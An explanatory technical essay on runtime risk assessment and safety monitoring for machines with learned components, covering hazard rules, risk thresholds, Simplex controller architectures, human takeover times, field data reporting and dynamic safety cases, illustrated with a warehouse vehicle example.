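The AutoS² project tried a similar approach on physical machines. inIT, a German institute for industrial information technology, worked on it with Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, the testing company TÜV SÜD and the component maker Phoenix Contact. *Automatische Bewertung und Überwachung von Safety- & Security-Eigenschaften* (Kleen, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. Each machine carries a description of its hazards, interfaces, safety functions and countermeasures. The descriptions use the asset administration shell, a common German format for digital records of industrial equipment.

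An algorithm collects these descriptions and checks the plant's safety and its security against attacks. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA had announced "AI-based algorithms" for this purpose, but Kleen and colleagues describe a rule-based one. Fixed rules are probably the better choice here, because an engineer can trace why a plant failed the check. As with SQUADfps, people must first identify each machine's own hazards, which the software then combines automatically.

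According to Phoenix Contact's *On the way to intelligent safety of machinery* (2024), the partners demonstrated the method on a sample production line in the SmartFactoryOWL, a model factory in Lemgo, and planned further tests. The AutoS² Project has published code for a prototype of the security assessment, but not for the safety assessment. *Reconfigure production systems safely (AutoS²)*, a page by it's OWL, the technology network behind the project, gives an expected cost saving of up to 70%, not a measured one.

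*BaSySafe*, a related project from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), leaves more of the work to people. It describes a tool for viewing, editing and combining risk assessments of assembly systems. An engineer who replaces one machine could reuse the assessments of the others.

### Hazard rules in the Intel and TÜV SÜD proposal

Software that retrieves a stored list of hazards won't detect that a harmless surface has become hot. In *Guideline for operating resilient and flexible production facilities using runtime risk management*, Borsum, Donitzky and colleagues therefore propose describing the conditions under which a hazard arises. They work for Intel and TÜV SÜD, which have a commercial interest in the idea. The paper recommends security and reliability features of Intel processors for running the system, and TÜV SÜD is developing a prototype of the software.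 This commercial interest is a reason for caution about their prediction that runtime risk management will become widespread.

The proposed system stores information about the plant in a knowledge graph, a network that links each piece of data to its meaning and context. Experts write hazard rules that search this network. A rule for burns, for example, finds any current temperature measurement above the burn threshold. If a technician adds another sensor, the rule covers it automatically, whereas in conventional control software someone would have to connect that sensor to the threshold.

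The search works only if the data are labelled correctly. A sensor's data sheet may give 400 °C as the highest temperature the sensor can measure. Unless a label distinguishes this limit from an actual measurement, the software would report a burn hazard at a cold machine. Labelling a real measurement as a fixed limit is more dangerous, because the software would then miss a hot surface.

An active hazard rule means only that an injury is possible. A surface may be hot, for example, with nobody near it. The software therefore combines the active rules with information about where people are and compares the resulting risk with a fixed acceptance level. Borsum and colleagues give no formula for this step. They write that the risk is low when few rules are active, but the number of active rules would be a poor measure of risk, because one rule about a falling steel beam may matter more than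 five about warm surfaces.

Safety rules describe which protective measures reduce which hazards. People must enter the measures at design time because each one must meet particular standards. If the available measures are insufficient, the software can suggest others and calculate their effect, but for now a person approves the choice. In principle, the proposal automates hazard identification, risk estimation, risk evaluation and part of the choice of measures.

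The much smaller demonstration uses an unfenced robot arm with a two-finger gripper to move cardboard boxes between two tables. The first hazard rule compares the weight of the box with the arm's speed limit. If the arm could drop the box at that speed, the software reports an unsafe state before the arm moves, and a lower speed limit resolves it. Light boxes can still travel fast, whereas a fixed limit would have to be low enough for the heaviest. In the second test, a laser sensor detects a person nearby and the software activates virtual walls that the arm is not allowed to cross. The sensor and the robot have no direct connection, so an engineer could replace the sensor without reprogramming the robot.

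These tests show that the software can connect separate machines through shared data. Borsum and colleagues do not report how quickly the system reacted, or whether it missed hazards or raised false alarms. They tested it on one arm with two known hazards, a much simpler setting than the large, changing factories for which they propose it.

A second case, implemented in open-source software from an association of small manufacturers, applies the data model to metal-cutting machines and air filters. The rules check that each cutter is linked to a filter and that the filter is running while the cutter works. Another rule works out how the metal being cut changes the waste class of the filter cartridge. These rules are useful, but they don't estimate risk.

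Large systems also can't guarantee a consistent answer within a fixed time, so Borsum and colleagues leave the basic safety functions in each machine. Suppose the warehouse vehicle receives data from fixed cameras showing that nobody can reach its path for at least 10 seconds. If the connection then fails, the vehicle can keep its speed at first, but within those 10 seconds it must slow to a speed at which its own sensors are sufficient. Slowing from 3 to 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared takes 1.5 seconds, so the vehicle must start braking within 8.5 seconds.

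### Foreseen variants and shared vocabulary

Borsum and colleagues argue that conventional safety concepts can't handle situations nobody foresaw at design time. Their own rules share this problem to a lesser degree, because experts must write them in advance. The burn rule can detect a hot surface where nobody expected one, but the system will miss any kind of hazard that has no rule.

ConSerts have the same limit. Schneider and colleagues describe them as dividing an unknown context into "foreseen variants". If a tractor can't meet a demand in the certificate, the baler falls back to restricted operation, which is safe but may be unnecessarily slow. But if the baler's maker didn't foresee steep, wet slopes, the certificate contains no demand about them and may permit full automation on a hillside where the tractor can't hold the load. More detailed certificates could use probabilities instead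 of fixed levels, but they would still cover only the conditions someone had foreseen.

Makers also need to define safety properties in the same way. Agricultural manufacturers already have common guidelines for how a baler requests a speed from a tractor, but these don't specify how safely the tractor will respond. For that, Schneider and colleagues call for standard definitions of safety properties in each industry. Suppose one maker counts any unintended movement as self-acceleration, while another ignores creeping below walking pace. Both could promise level d, and the software would accept the combination, even though the second tractor might still roll over someone's foot. Runtime evidence that depends on several machines needs common definitions too.

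Learned components make this harder because their makers seldom have enough evidence for a firm guarantee. The warehouse vehicle's certificate could include a guarantee at level d that the vehicle stops for anything in the scanner's zone, but not that the camera model recognises people. If the conveyor may run during docking only when the vehicle can tell a worker's arm from a pallet, the scanner can't meet that requirement, and there isn't enough evidence to guarantee that the camera model does. The conveyor then has to stop for every docking, even if the camera model usually works well.

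An uncertainty wrapper could supply evidence at runtime, such as that the model's current error probability is below 1%. The vehicle could then withdraw a guarantee weaker than level d when the lens gets dirty, but that error rate would be far too high for level d even with a clean lens.

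## Deciding what to do with the result, with or without a person

Software usually compares the risk estimate with a threshold, then lets the machine continue, slows it down, switches it to a fallback, stops it or calls a person. *LeanSafeHRC*, the monitor for human-robot work, has four risk levels. At "safe" the robot may continue, at "warning" it must at least slow down, at "danger" it must make a protective stop, and at "emergency" it must make an emergency stop. The distance to the person determines the initial level, and excessive speed or contact force can only raise it. The monitor always picks the mildest response that the level permits.

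The rules also permit stricter responses at every level. That makes sense for a robot arm bolted to a table, but not for every machine. An emergency stop by the warehouse vehicle creates a new hazard if a forklift truck is close behind or the vehicle comes to rest across a fire exit.

### Deriving a threshold from accepted harm

Borsum and colleagues expect the acceptable level of risk to come from standards, society or common sense. Some industries have published numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

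Suppose the warehouse accepts one serious injury per million operating hours, and one in 100 collisions at the vehicle's normal speed causes such an injury. It can then accept 0.0001 collisions an hour. Rearranging ReSonAte's collision formula gives the limit for the camera model:

highest acceptable camera failure probability = accepted collision rate / (encounters per hour × scanner failure probability)

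With two encounters an hour and a scanner that fails in 0.1% of them, the limit on the camera model's failure rate is 0.0001/(2 × 0.001), or 5%. In normal conditions the model fails in 1% of encounters, so the vehicle may continue. In glare it fails in 10%, so the vehicle has to slow down.

The limit changes with the situation. If dirt raises the scanner's failure probability to 1%, the limit falls to 0.5%. On a night when somebody crosses the vehicle's path only once every five hours, the limit rises to 50%. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* compares fixed thresholds with ones that adapt in this way. In the simplest design, the software ignores the model's output when the output's uncertainty exceeds the threshold and assumes the worst case, such as somebody being in the aisle.

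A designer could get around adaptive thresholds by dividing "people in the aisle" into a hundred situations, each so rare that its risk looks negligible. The same paper cites a rule against this in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Under that rule, the list of situations must not be so detailed that it inappropriately lowers the required level of safety.

Engineers also need to quantify the estimate's margin of error, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. If the best estimate for the camera model is 4% but the upper confidence limit is 8%, the cautious choice is to compare the 8% with the threshold.

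Many runtime scores have no such link to accepted harm. *LabGuard* (2026), a system that enforces laboratory rules on robots, adds up scores for speed (weighted 0.25), proximity (0.25), chemical hazard (0.30) and uncertainty (0.20). Its designers chose these weights by hand, so nobody can tell how many injuries a threshold of 0.5 would allow. *ReAP* (2026) derives its thresholds from successful robot runs and varies them during the task, because normal risk scores differ between grasping an object and moving through free space. This helps to control false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that injuries stay at an accepted level.

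A threshold based on current practice can drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with general-purpose AI, a shifting baseline can hide a rise in absolute risk. If the warehouse accepted any monthly collision rate up to 10% higher than the previous month's, the accepted rate could triple in a year.

### A second threshold for speeding up again

As dust drifts past the lens, the estimated failure probability may fluctuate between 4.8% and 5.2%. With a single threshold at 5%, the vehicle would keep braking and accelerating, which could shake its load loose and confuse people nearby. Engineers can prevent this by adding a lower threshold, so that the vehicle slows down above 5% and speeds up again only below 3%. The upper threshold has to stay at 5% because it is based on how much harm is accepted. The vehicle therefore sometimes drives slowly when it could safely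 go faster.

A minimum waiting time has a similar effect. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a delivery robot that switches between a learned controller and a conventional one. Rapid switching can make the robot swing from side to side, even if each controller is stable on its own. After a switch to the conventional controller, the learned one regains control only if a set time has passed and its next action would keep the robot in the safe region.

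### The Simplex architecture

The delivery robot's two controllers form a Simplex architecture. A complex controller, often a learned one, normally drives the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A decision module checks what the complex controller is about to do. If that action might soon leave the simple controller unable to keep the machine safe, the module switches to the simple controller.

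*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. At 3 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle needs 5.4 metres to stop. If it is 2 metres from a shelf at that speed, it hasn't hit anything but is no longer in a recoverable state. The decision module also has to allow for the distance the vehicle travels between checks. At ten checks a second, that is 0.3 metres, so the simple controller must take over 5.7 metres from the shelf.

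The simple controller can handle just part of the job. In Auto GCAS, an aircraft system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it only performs a fixed roll and pull manoeuvre. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement about 2 metres wide. To decide when the conventional controller must take over, the team calculated how far it would stray from different starting positions. In simulation, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as established controllers, but field tests have been only preliminary.

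In the traditional Simplex architecture, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after taking over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to hand control back and to retrain the learned controller after a mistake. A shield is a milder intervention that rejects or changes individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest using shields for local violations and switching fully to the simple controller when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

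Engineers usually verify the simple backup controller, the monitor and the decision module in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. But runtime checks take computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) contrasts them with switching rules that engineers calculate beforehand, which are fast but can be overcautious.

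### Synergistic Simplex

Overcaution was a problem in Perception Simplex, a design for driverless cars. A learned model drives the car while a conventional program searches laser measurements for obstacles the model has missed. The program is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. But it doesn't identify which lane an obstacle is in, and its only response is a full stop, so it may stop the car unnecessarily for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

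*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. The safety layer reports the obstacle to the planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the safety check, the car brakes. The safety layer also uses the lane boundaries that the learned model detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

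Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues allow it if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The safety layer also may not use anything the learned obstacle detector depends on, such as a program that prepares its images, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. They prove that under these conditions, the safety layer still prevents a collision when the only fault is a missed obstacle.

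If lane detection fails too, Synergistic Simplex is less safe than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. If each fault has a 50% chance of affecting the next stage, a car in which both functions fail acts unsafely in 62.5% of cases with Synergistic Simplex, 50% with Perception Simplex and 75% without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. However, their definition of independence allows both functions to use the same sensor data, so a dirty camera could cause both faults at once. Their evaluation assumes that sensors don't fail and lane detection is correct.

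They tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. In every run, they made the learned model miss an obstacle. Each combination of design and obstacle position had ten runs:

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | Obstacle in next lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
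| Learned model alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The lane information clearly helped, although with ten runs the true completion rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The planner in this test couldn't accept warnings from the safety layer, so the team tested that link separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They haven't tested both links together or on a real vehicle. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it wouldn't apply to a person stepping into the warehouse vehicle's path.

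### Which decisions to leave to a person

Semi-automated assessment is suitable only when a person has time to think. Whether they should decide also depends on how easily somebody could undo a mistake. For the warehouse vehicle, the decisions could be divided as follows:

| Decision | Time available | Consequence of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person ahead | About a second | An unnecessary stop or an injury | Software |
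| Slow down because of a dirty lens | Seconds | Lost time or a higher risk of collision | Software, which also informs staff |
| Restart after an unexplained stop | Minutes | Possibly an injury | Supervisor |
| Raise the speed limit in an aisle | Days | A higher risk until somebody notices | Safety engineer |

Borsum and colleagues consider their software ready for decisions that leave time for human approval, such as those made while setting up a plant or planning maintenance. For automatic changes, they call for a second, independent program to check the proposals. They also warn that no standard covers such a system, so after an accident a company might have to prove it was not at fault.

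Human approval doesn't settle who is accountable if the person is overloaded. If one supervisor oversees 20 vehicles and each asks for approval five times an hour, the supervisor has at most 36 seconds per decision. They will probably start approving requests without checking them, and so be responsible for decisions they don't really control. Designers could reduce this load by letting the software add precautions by itself and ask a person only before it removes one in a way the designer hasn't approved in advance.

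Software agents, which carry out tasks on computers, raise the same question of how much review each action needs. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner, a framework that gives riskier tasks more review and computing resources. For example, an agent could read a file without review, but a person would check its request to delete a customer database. They also describe a method that estimates an upper limit on unobserved risk and allows an action only if the available capacity exceeds that limit by a safety margin. With such methods, a dangerous task gets the least review if the software misclassifies it as harmless.

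### Late takeovers

Calling a person is an effective safeguard only if they can respond in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars. In an analysis of 520 cases, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need much longer than the average. Researchers have suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. Requests that come too early can also be dangerous, because drivers may take them for false alarms.

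Real cars may give drivers far less time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations their automation couldn't handle, and the cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the driver assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. This shows that the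 danger often peaks after the person has taken control. It doesn't prove that the handover made matters worse, because the gap was already shrinking and the assistance might not have braked any earlier.

At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle travels about 4 metres in 2.72 seconds, more than twice its stopping distance. It should therefore stop first, then call a supervisor, which also fits the duty in EU machinery law to alert a supervisor to dangerous situations. Schneider and colleagues similarly prefer cars that need no driver to cars whose driver may look away but must take over on request. They doubt that today's cars can detect problems early enough to warn the driver in time.

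### Ignored alarms and over-reliance

*Deciding with the machine* describes two opposite mistakes in hospitals. One nurse has seen dozens of false sepsis alarms and dismisses the next one by reflex. A less experienced nurse delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system hasn't raised an alarm. Warehouse staff could make both mistakes with a single monitor, by ignoring its alarms and by assuming an aisle is safe when the monitor is silent.

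According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may perform worse with an automated aid than without one if its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. They often use such aids anyway to save mental effort. High overall reliability can also be misleading. The monitor in an earlier example was right in 95% of encounters, but it raised about 50 false alarms and only 9 justified ones. Staff mostly notice the alarms, so they would probably consider it unreliable.

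The evidence on how people react to false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings less often when the system gave more false alarms. But in its own experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. It also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. So an operator can't assume that a more accurate monitor will get more attention, and should test it with the staff who will use it.

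### Assuring the assessor

If the risk assessment uses a learned model, that model may also need to be assessed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that adaptive thresholds involve circular reasoning, because engineers need reliable perception to justify a threshold that is there because perception may be unreliable. For example, the warehouse vehicle could tolerate a 50% failure probability on a quiet night because it has detected hardly anyone. But if the camera model misses half the people, there may be more people around than the vehicle has recorded.

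Schneider and colleagues rely on their conventional last layer for safety, even if the risk prediction above it uses AI. If the system wrongly predicts an empty aisle, the scanner still stops the vehicle. They leave open whether safety measures for AI models can ever be as effective as those for conventional software, but the layers make it possible to use such models before that question is answered.

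This works only if the last layer is sufficient by itself and the other layers cannot weaken it, for instance by shortening the scanner's protective zone. Even a simple last layer depends on its inputs and settings. *LeanSafeHRC*'s proof, for example, covers neither the sensors nor the choice of thresholds. Zheng and colleagues caution that if users base the thresholds on tests, the results are evidence and not a formal guarantee.

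### Relaxing safety margins

Schneider and colleagues want to use risk estimates to relax worst-case assumptions. For example, a conventional design would stop a machine that has a fault, but the machine could keep working if the fault poses little risk in the current situation. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* applies the idea to the distance between vehicles in a platoon. The worst case for the vehicle behind is that the one in front has excellent grip and can brake very hard. At 20 metres per second, the front vehicle needs about 20 metres to stop on a dry road, but about 41 metres if the road offers half the grip. If a learned model classifies the road as slippery, the second vehicle can follow about 20 metres closer, but that gap is about 20 metres too short if the road is actually dry.

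The motive is partly economic. Borsum and colleagues call the productivity lost to slow-moving robots "an unacceptable price" given international competition. A threshold alone doesn't stop economic pressure from raising the average risk. In normal conditions, the warehouse vehicle causes 0.00002 collisions an hour, and the threshold is 0.0001. If the vehicle sped up whenever its estimated risk was below the threshold, its collision rate could rise fivefold without exceeding the threshold.

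However, a machine can also use its estimates to be more careful where the risk is highest. In the earlier dust example, the vehicle spends 1% of its time in thick dust, where it causes 0.05 collisions an hour, compared with 0.000005 in clean air. The average is about 0.0005 collisions an hour. Suppose the vehicle now crawls through dust, which cuts the risk there to a tenth, and drives faster in clean air, which makes the risk there ten times as high. The average falls to about 0.0001, so the vehicle causes about a fifth as many collisions an hour while driving faster 99% of the time.

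This result depends on the monitor detecting the dust. If it misses half of the dusty periods, the vehicle drives through them at the higher speed. If that speed also makes the risk in dust ten times as high, the average rises to about 0.0026 collisions an hour, five times the original figure. In this example, the change makes the vehicle safer only if the monitor misses less than about 8% of the dusty time. The designer would have to test the monitor in real dust before allowing the higher speed.

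## Information that operators and designers need from each other

The operator knows the warehouse and the designer knows the camera model, so each needs information from the other. Without it, both may rely on a wrong risk estimate for years.

### What the operator should report

Different records correct different parts of the risk assessment:

| Record | Example from the warehouse | What it corrects |
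|---|---|---|
| Hours of use and encounters with people | 4,000 hours, 8,000 encounters | Exposure |
| Operating conditions | Low sun through an open door, dust, a wet floor | The machine's limits, and the conditions to which each failure probability applies |
| How often each safeguard acted | Scanner stops, with time and place | The probability of a dangerous event, and the failure rate of the barrier before the scanner |
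| Human interventions | A worker presses the emergency stop | The probability of a dangerous event, and how much safety depends on alert staff |
| Near misses and injuries | Somebody jumps aside, or bruises an ankle | Severity, the chance of avoiding harm, and gaps in the list of hazards |
| Monitor alarms | A dust alarm although the lens is clean | The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates |
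| Unplanned uses | Workers tow a broken vehicle with a working one | The list of hazards and foreseeable misuse |
| Changes to the site or settings | New lamps, a higher speed limit | The assumptions behind earlier estimates |
| Software version | 14 vehicles run version 3.2 of the camera model | Which records the designer may add together |

Every rate needs to be calculated per hour or per encounter, using data from a single software version. If half the fleet received an update in March, a figure for the whole year combines two versions and doesn't give the rate for either.

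The designer has to choose many of these measurements early, because they determine which sensors and data connections the vehicle needs. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) draws this lesson from a research project with four driverless prototypes. In one example, safety engineers want to know the probability that the car will fail to detect a pedestrian at a crossing, but the car cannot measure this directly. The paper suggests substitutes, such as the perception model's uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed. For the warehouse vehicle, scanner stops are a more direct substitute.

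### How an average can hide a loading door

Suppose the camera model missed 10 people in 1,000 test encounters before sale. In use, a miss leads to a scanner stop if the person stays in the vehicle's path. The vehicle logs each stop with a few seconds of camera images, and a reviewer separates the people from the pallets. After some months, the operators of the fleet report 500 missed people in 20,000 encounters:

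| Source | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before sale | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Fleet, near a sunlit loading door | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Fleet, everywhere else | 18,000 | 100 | 0.6% |
| Whole fleet | 20,000 | 500 | 2.5% |
| Tests and fleet together | 21,000 | 510 | 2.4% |

The designer couldn't tell from the 500 misses alone whether the model was doing well or badly. The same count in 100,000 encounters would be a miss rate of 0.5%, half the rate in the tests.

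Near the door the rate is 20%, four times the 5% limit derived earlier from the accepted rate of injuries, while elsewhere the model does better than in the tests. A designer who knew the number of encounters but not their location would calculate an overall rate of 2.4% and conclude that the model was somewhat worse than expected everywhere. Because 2.4% is below the limit, the vehicles could apparently carry on as before. Slowing down every vehicle would waste time in most of the warehouse, and retraining the model on more images of ordinary aisles might not help at the door.

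Herd and colleagues distinguish two responses to such a breakdown. If plenty of evidence shows poor performance, as at the loading door, the model needs improvement. If performance looks adequate but there is little evidence, the engineers need more tests in that situation. A single failure is also weak evidence. Their road images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain detection rate is 0%, but their formula gives 33% with very high uncertainty, which is a reason to collect more images before judging the model.

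The scanner doesn't reveal the camera model's miss if the person walks on before the vehicle gets close. If that happens in a quarter of all misses, the true number of misses is about 667 and the true miss rate is 3.3%. Staff could estimate this share by watching a few sample hours of footage from a fixed camera. When the scanner itself fails, there is also no stop to log, so staff learn of the failure only from a witness or a collision. Low sun may disturb the scanner too, so the operator should test it at the door with a test object at the hour when the sun shines in.

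### What the designer should send back

Operators need to know the operating limits and the assumptions behind them. *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner) proposes a standard description of AI systems for risk assessment, based on interviews with data scientists. Its example is also a driverless vehicle that detects people by camera. The first of three diagrams covers the intended purpose, operating conditions, interfaces, input and output data, the people involved and the human oversight. The other two cover the system's inner workings and the training of its models. The description includes the system's surroundings because they can greatly change the risk. For example, doors along a station platform make a driverless train much less dangerous to waiting passengers.

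A warehouse company needs less detail about the training and more about assumptions it can check. For example, staff can check "at least 200 lux on the floor, and no direct sun in the lens" more easily than "adequate lighting". With those specific limits, they would have noticed on the first sunny afternoon that the loading door didn't meet them.

Once the designer knows about the loading door, it should warn all its customers, including those that have reported no misses, because a warehouse that has run its vehicles only at night may be about to add a day shift. The designer can first send revised instructions, such as hanging a curtain in the doorway or limiting vehicles to walking pace there, since a better model will take longer.

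To improve the model, the designer has to find out what about the door causes the misses. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) outlines a method for robot arms that recognise people by camera. Engineers list the conditions that might affect recognition, such as the brightness of the work area and the speed of the person. Software then searches a simulation for combinations that bring the robot too close to somebody. The results update the probabilities in the risk model and show where the AI component needs retraining. The paper presents this as a plan, not yet tested in a factory. Field data would give such a search a starting point, which for the door is low sun from the side.

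An updated model can perform better on average but worse at some sites. Suppose a new version reduces the miss rate at the loading door from 20% to 2% but raises it elsewhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. In another 20,000 encounters with the same mix of places, it would miss 310 people instead of 500. But in a warehouse without a sunlit door, vehicles would miss more than twice as many people as before. The designer should therefore send the results for each situation along with the update, so that operators can decide whether and where to install it.

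### Dynamic safety cases

The designer might claim in the safety case that the camera model misses at most 1% of people within the operating limits. If those limits allow low sun, the fleet's records show that the claim is false at the loading door. The engineers then have to review every part of the safety case that depends on the claim, such as the permitted speed.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes making such reviews continuous. Engineers would identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor them during use, analyse the data and change the system or the argument in response, aiming to act before an accident forces them to. Denney said in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) that people have unfairly criticised safety cases because of a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about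 it".

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional objection to frequent revision, which is that an argument that needs updating after the system has gone into use was invalid to begin with. That fits the loading door, where the claim of 1% was probably never correct. But an argument can be correct at first and become wrong later, for example when the operator installs new lamps.

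### Safety performance indicators

Engineers need a measurable test to notice that a claim has failed. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls such a test a safety performance indicator. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a measured value with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. A miss rate of 1% is not an indicator by itself, because whether it is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. A measurement of how smoothly a car takes corners doesn't qualify either, unless a safety claim depends on it.

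For the warehouse vehicle, an indicator could be "no more than 10 scanner stops for people per 1,000 encounters, counted separately for each area". If the count in any area exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to find out why. This leading indicator can give a warning before anyone gets hurt. The number of collisions is a lagging indicator. It measures harm directly, but the estimated rate in normal conditions is only one collision in 50,000 hours, so counting collisions would take far too long to reveal the problem at the door.

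Koopman and Kane distinguish indicators from the monitors that can stop a vehicle. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, that incident may be the one the designer allowed for or the first of many. Telling which requires records from the whole fleet, so somebody has to collect them from all operators, and the designer is the obvious candidate.

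An indicator shows that a claim is false, but not how much the risk has changed. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai calculate the change for an aircraft that taxis along a runway with the help of a learned camera model. One barrier switches the model off when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. In their invented figures, the barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then delays the switch-off to get aircraft off the runway faster, and the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. The combined success rate is

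(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

According to the same records, the runway markings are obscured more often than assumed. With both corrections, the probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is about 1.5 times the approved baseline but still in the same broad risk class. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the baseline. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening of safeguards "practical drift". It is hard to notice because every change makes operations faster, and there may be no accident for years.

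Combining test and field results can also hide a change. In this example, the barrier worked in only 60% of operations after the operator changed it, but including the older tests raises the estimate to 71%. Starting a new count after the change and treating the old results as background would be more cautious. Ten operations are too few for a firm estimate, but the four failures already exceed the indicator's threshold of two in ten.

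Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want confidence to fall faster after failures in use than it would if the new results were simply added to the earlier test results. They tested their method on a model that detects traffic cones at road works. In tests before use, the model found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. During use, the software looks at ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the model misses at least half of the nearby cones. Suppose this happens in five of the ten frames. Adding five successes and five failures to the test results would lower the figure only to 95.5%.

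Their rule adds the new evidence and then, as a penalty, converts part of the belief in the claim into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Five violations in ten frames give 5/(10 + 2), so the software converts about 42% of the belief. Ten frames without a violation raise the belief only slightly. In their simulations, confidence fell promptly after violations and recovered slowly.

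A quick reaction is useful for an alarm, but the result no longer estimates the miss rate, so engineers shouldn't put it into a collision formula. Herd and Heinemann suggest avoiding overreaction by responding only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. The simulator gave them the true position of every cone, an advantage no warehouse has.

Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications. They study robots that work beside people and ask whether engineers can monitor, assess and update each part of the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists further difficulties. Systems in use can produce more evidence than anyone can process, updating the argument automatically takes a lot of computation, and common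 standards and suitable tools are lacking.

### Recorders, incident reports and machine-readable descriptions

An event recorder saves data from the last few seconds before a trigger, as the recorders in many cars do before a crash. For the warehouse vehicle, the trigger would be a scanner stop. A useful recording contains the camera images, the model's output, the scanner's measurements, the speed, the location and the software version, with timestamps from synchronised clocks. If the camera's clock is half a second off, an engineer may conclude that the model detected the person in time when in fact it reacted too late.

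A recorder that starts only when the vehicle stops collects failures but not successes. The vehicle also needs to count hours and encounters, and it should record some ordinary driving at random. Otherwise the designer could find that the sun was shining in 80% of the recordings but not know how often it shines during normal driving.

People have to report what the vehicle cannot sense, such as a forklift truck running into it from behind. A standard incident form makes reports comparable between sites. It needs a fixed definition of a near miss, for instance that the vehicle was moving faster than walking pace and came within a metre of somebody. It also needs space for free text so that people can report causes the form does not list.

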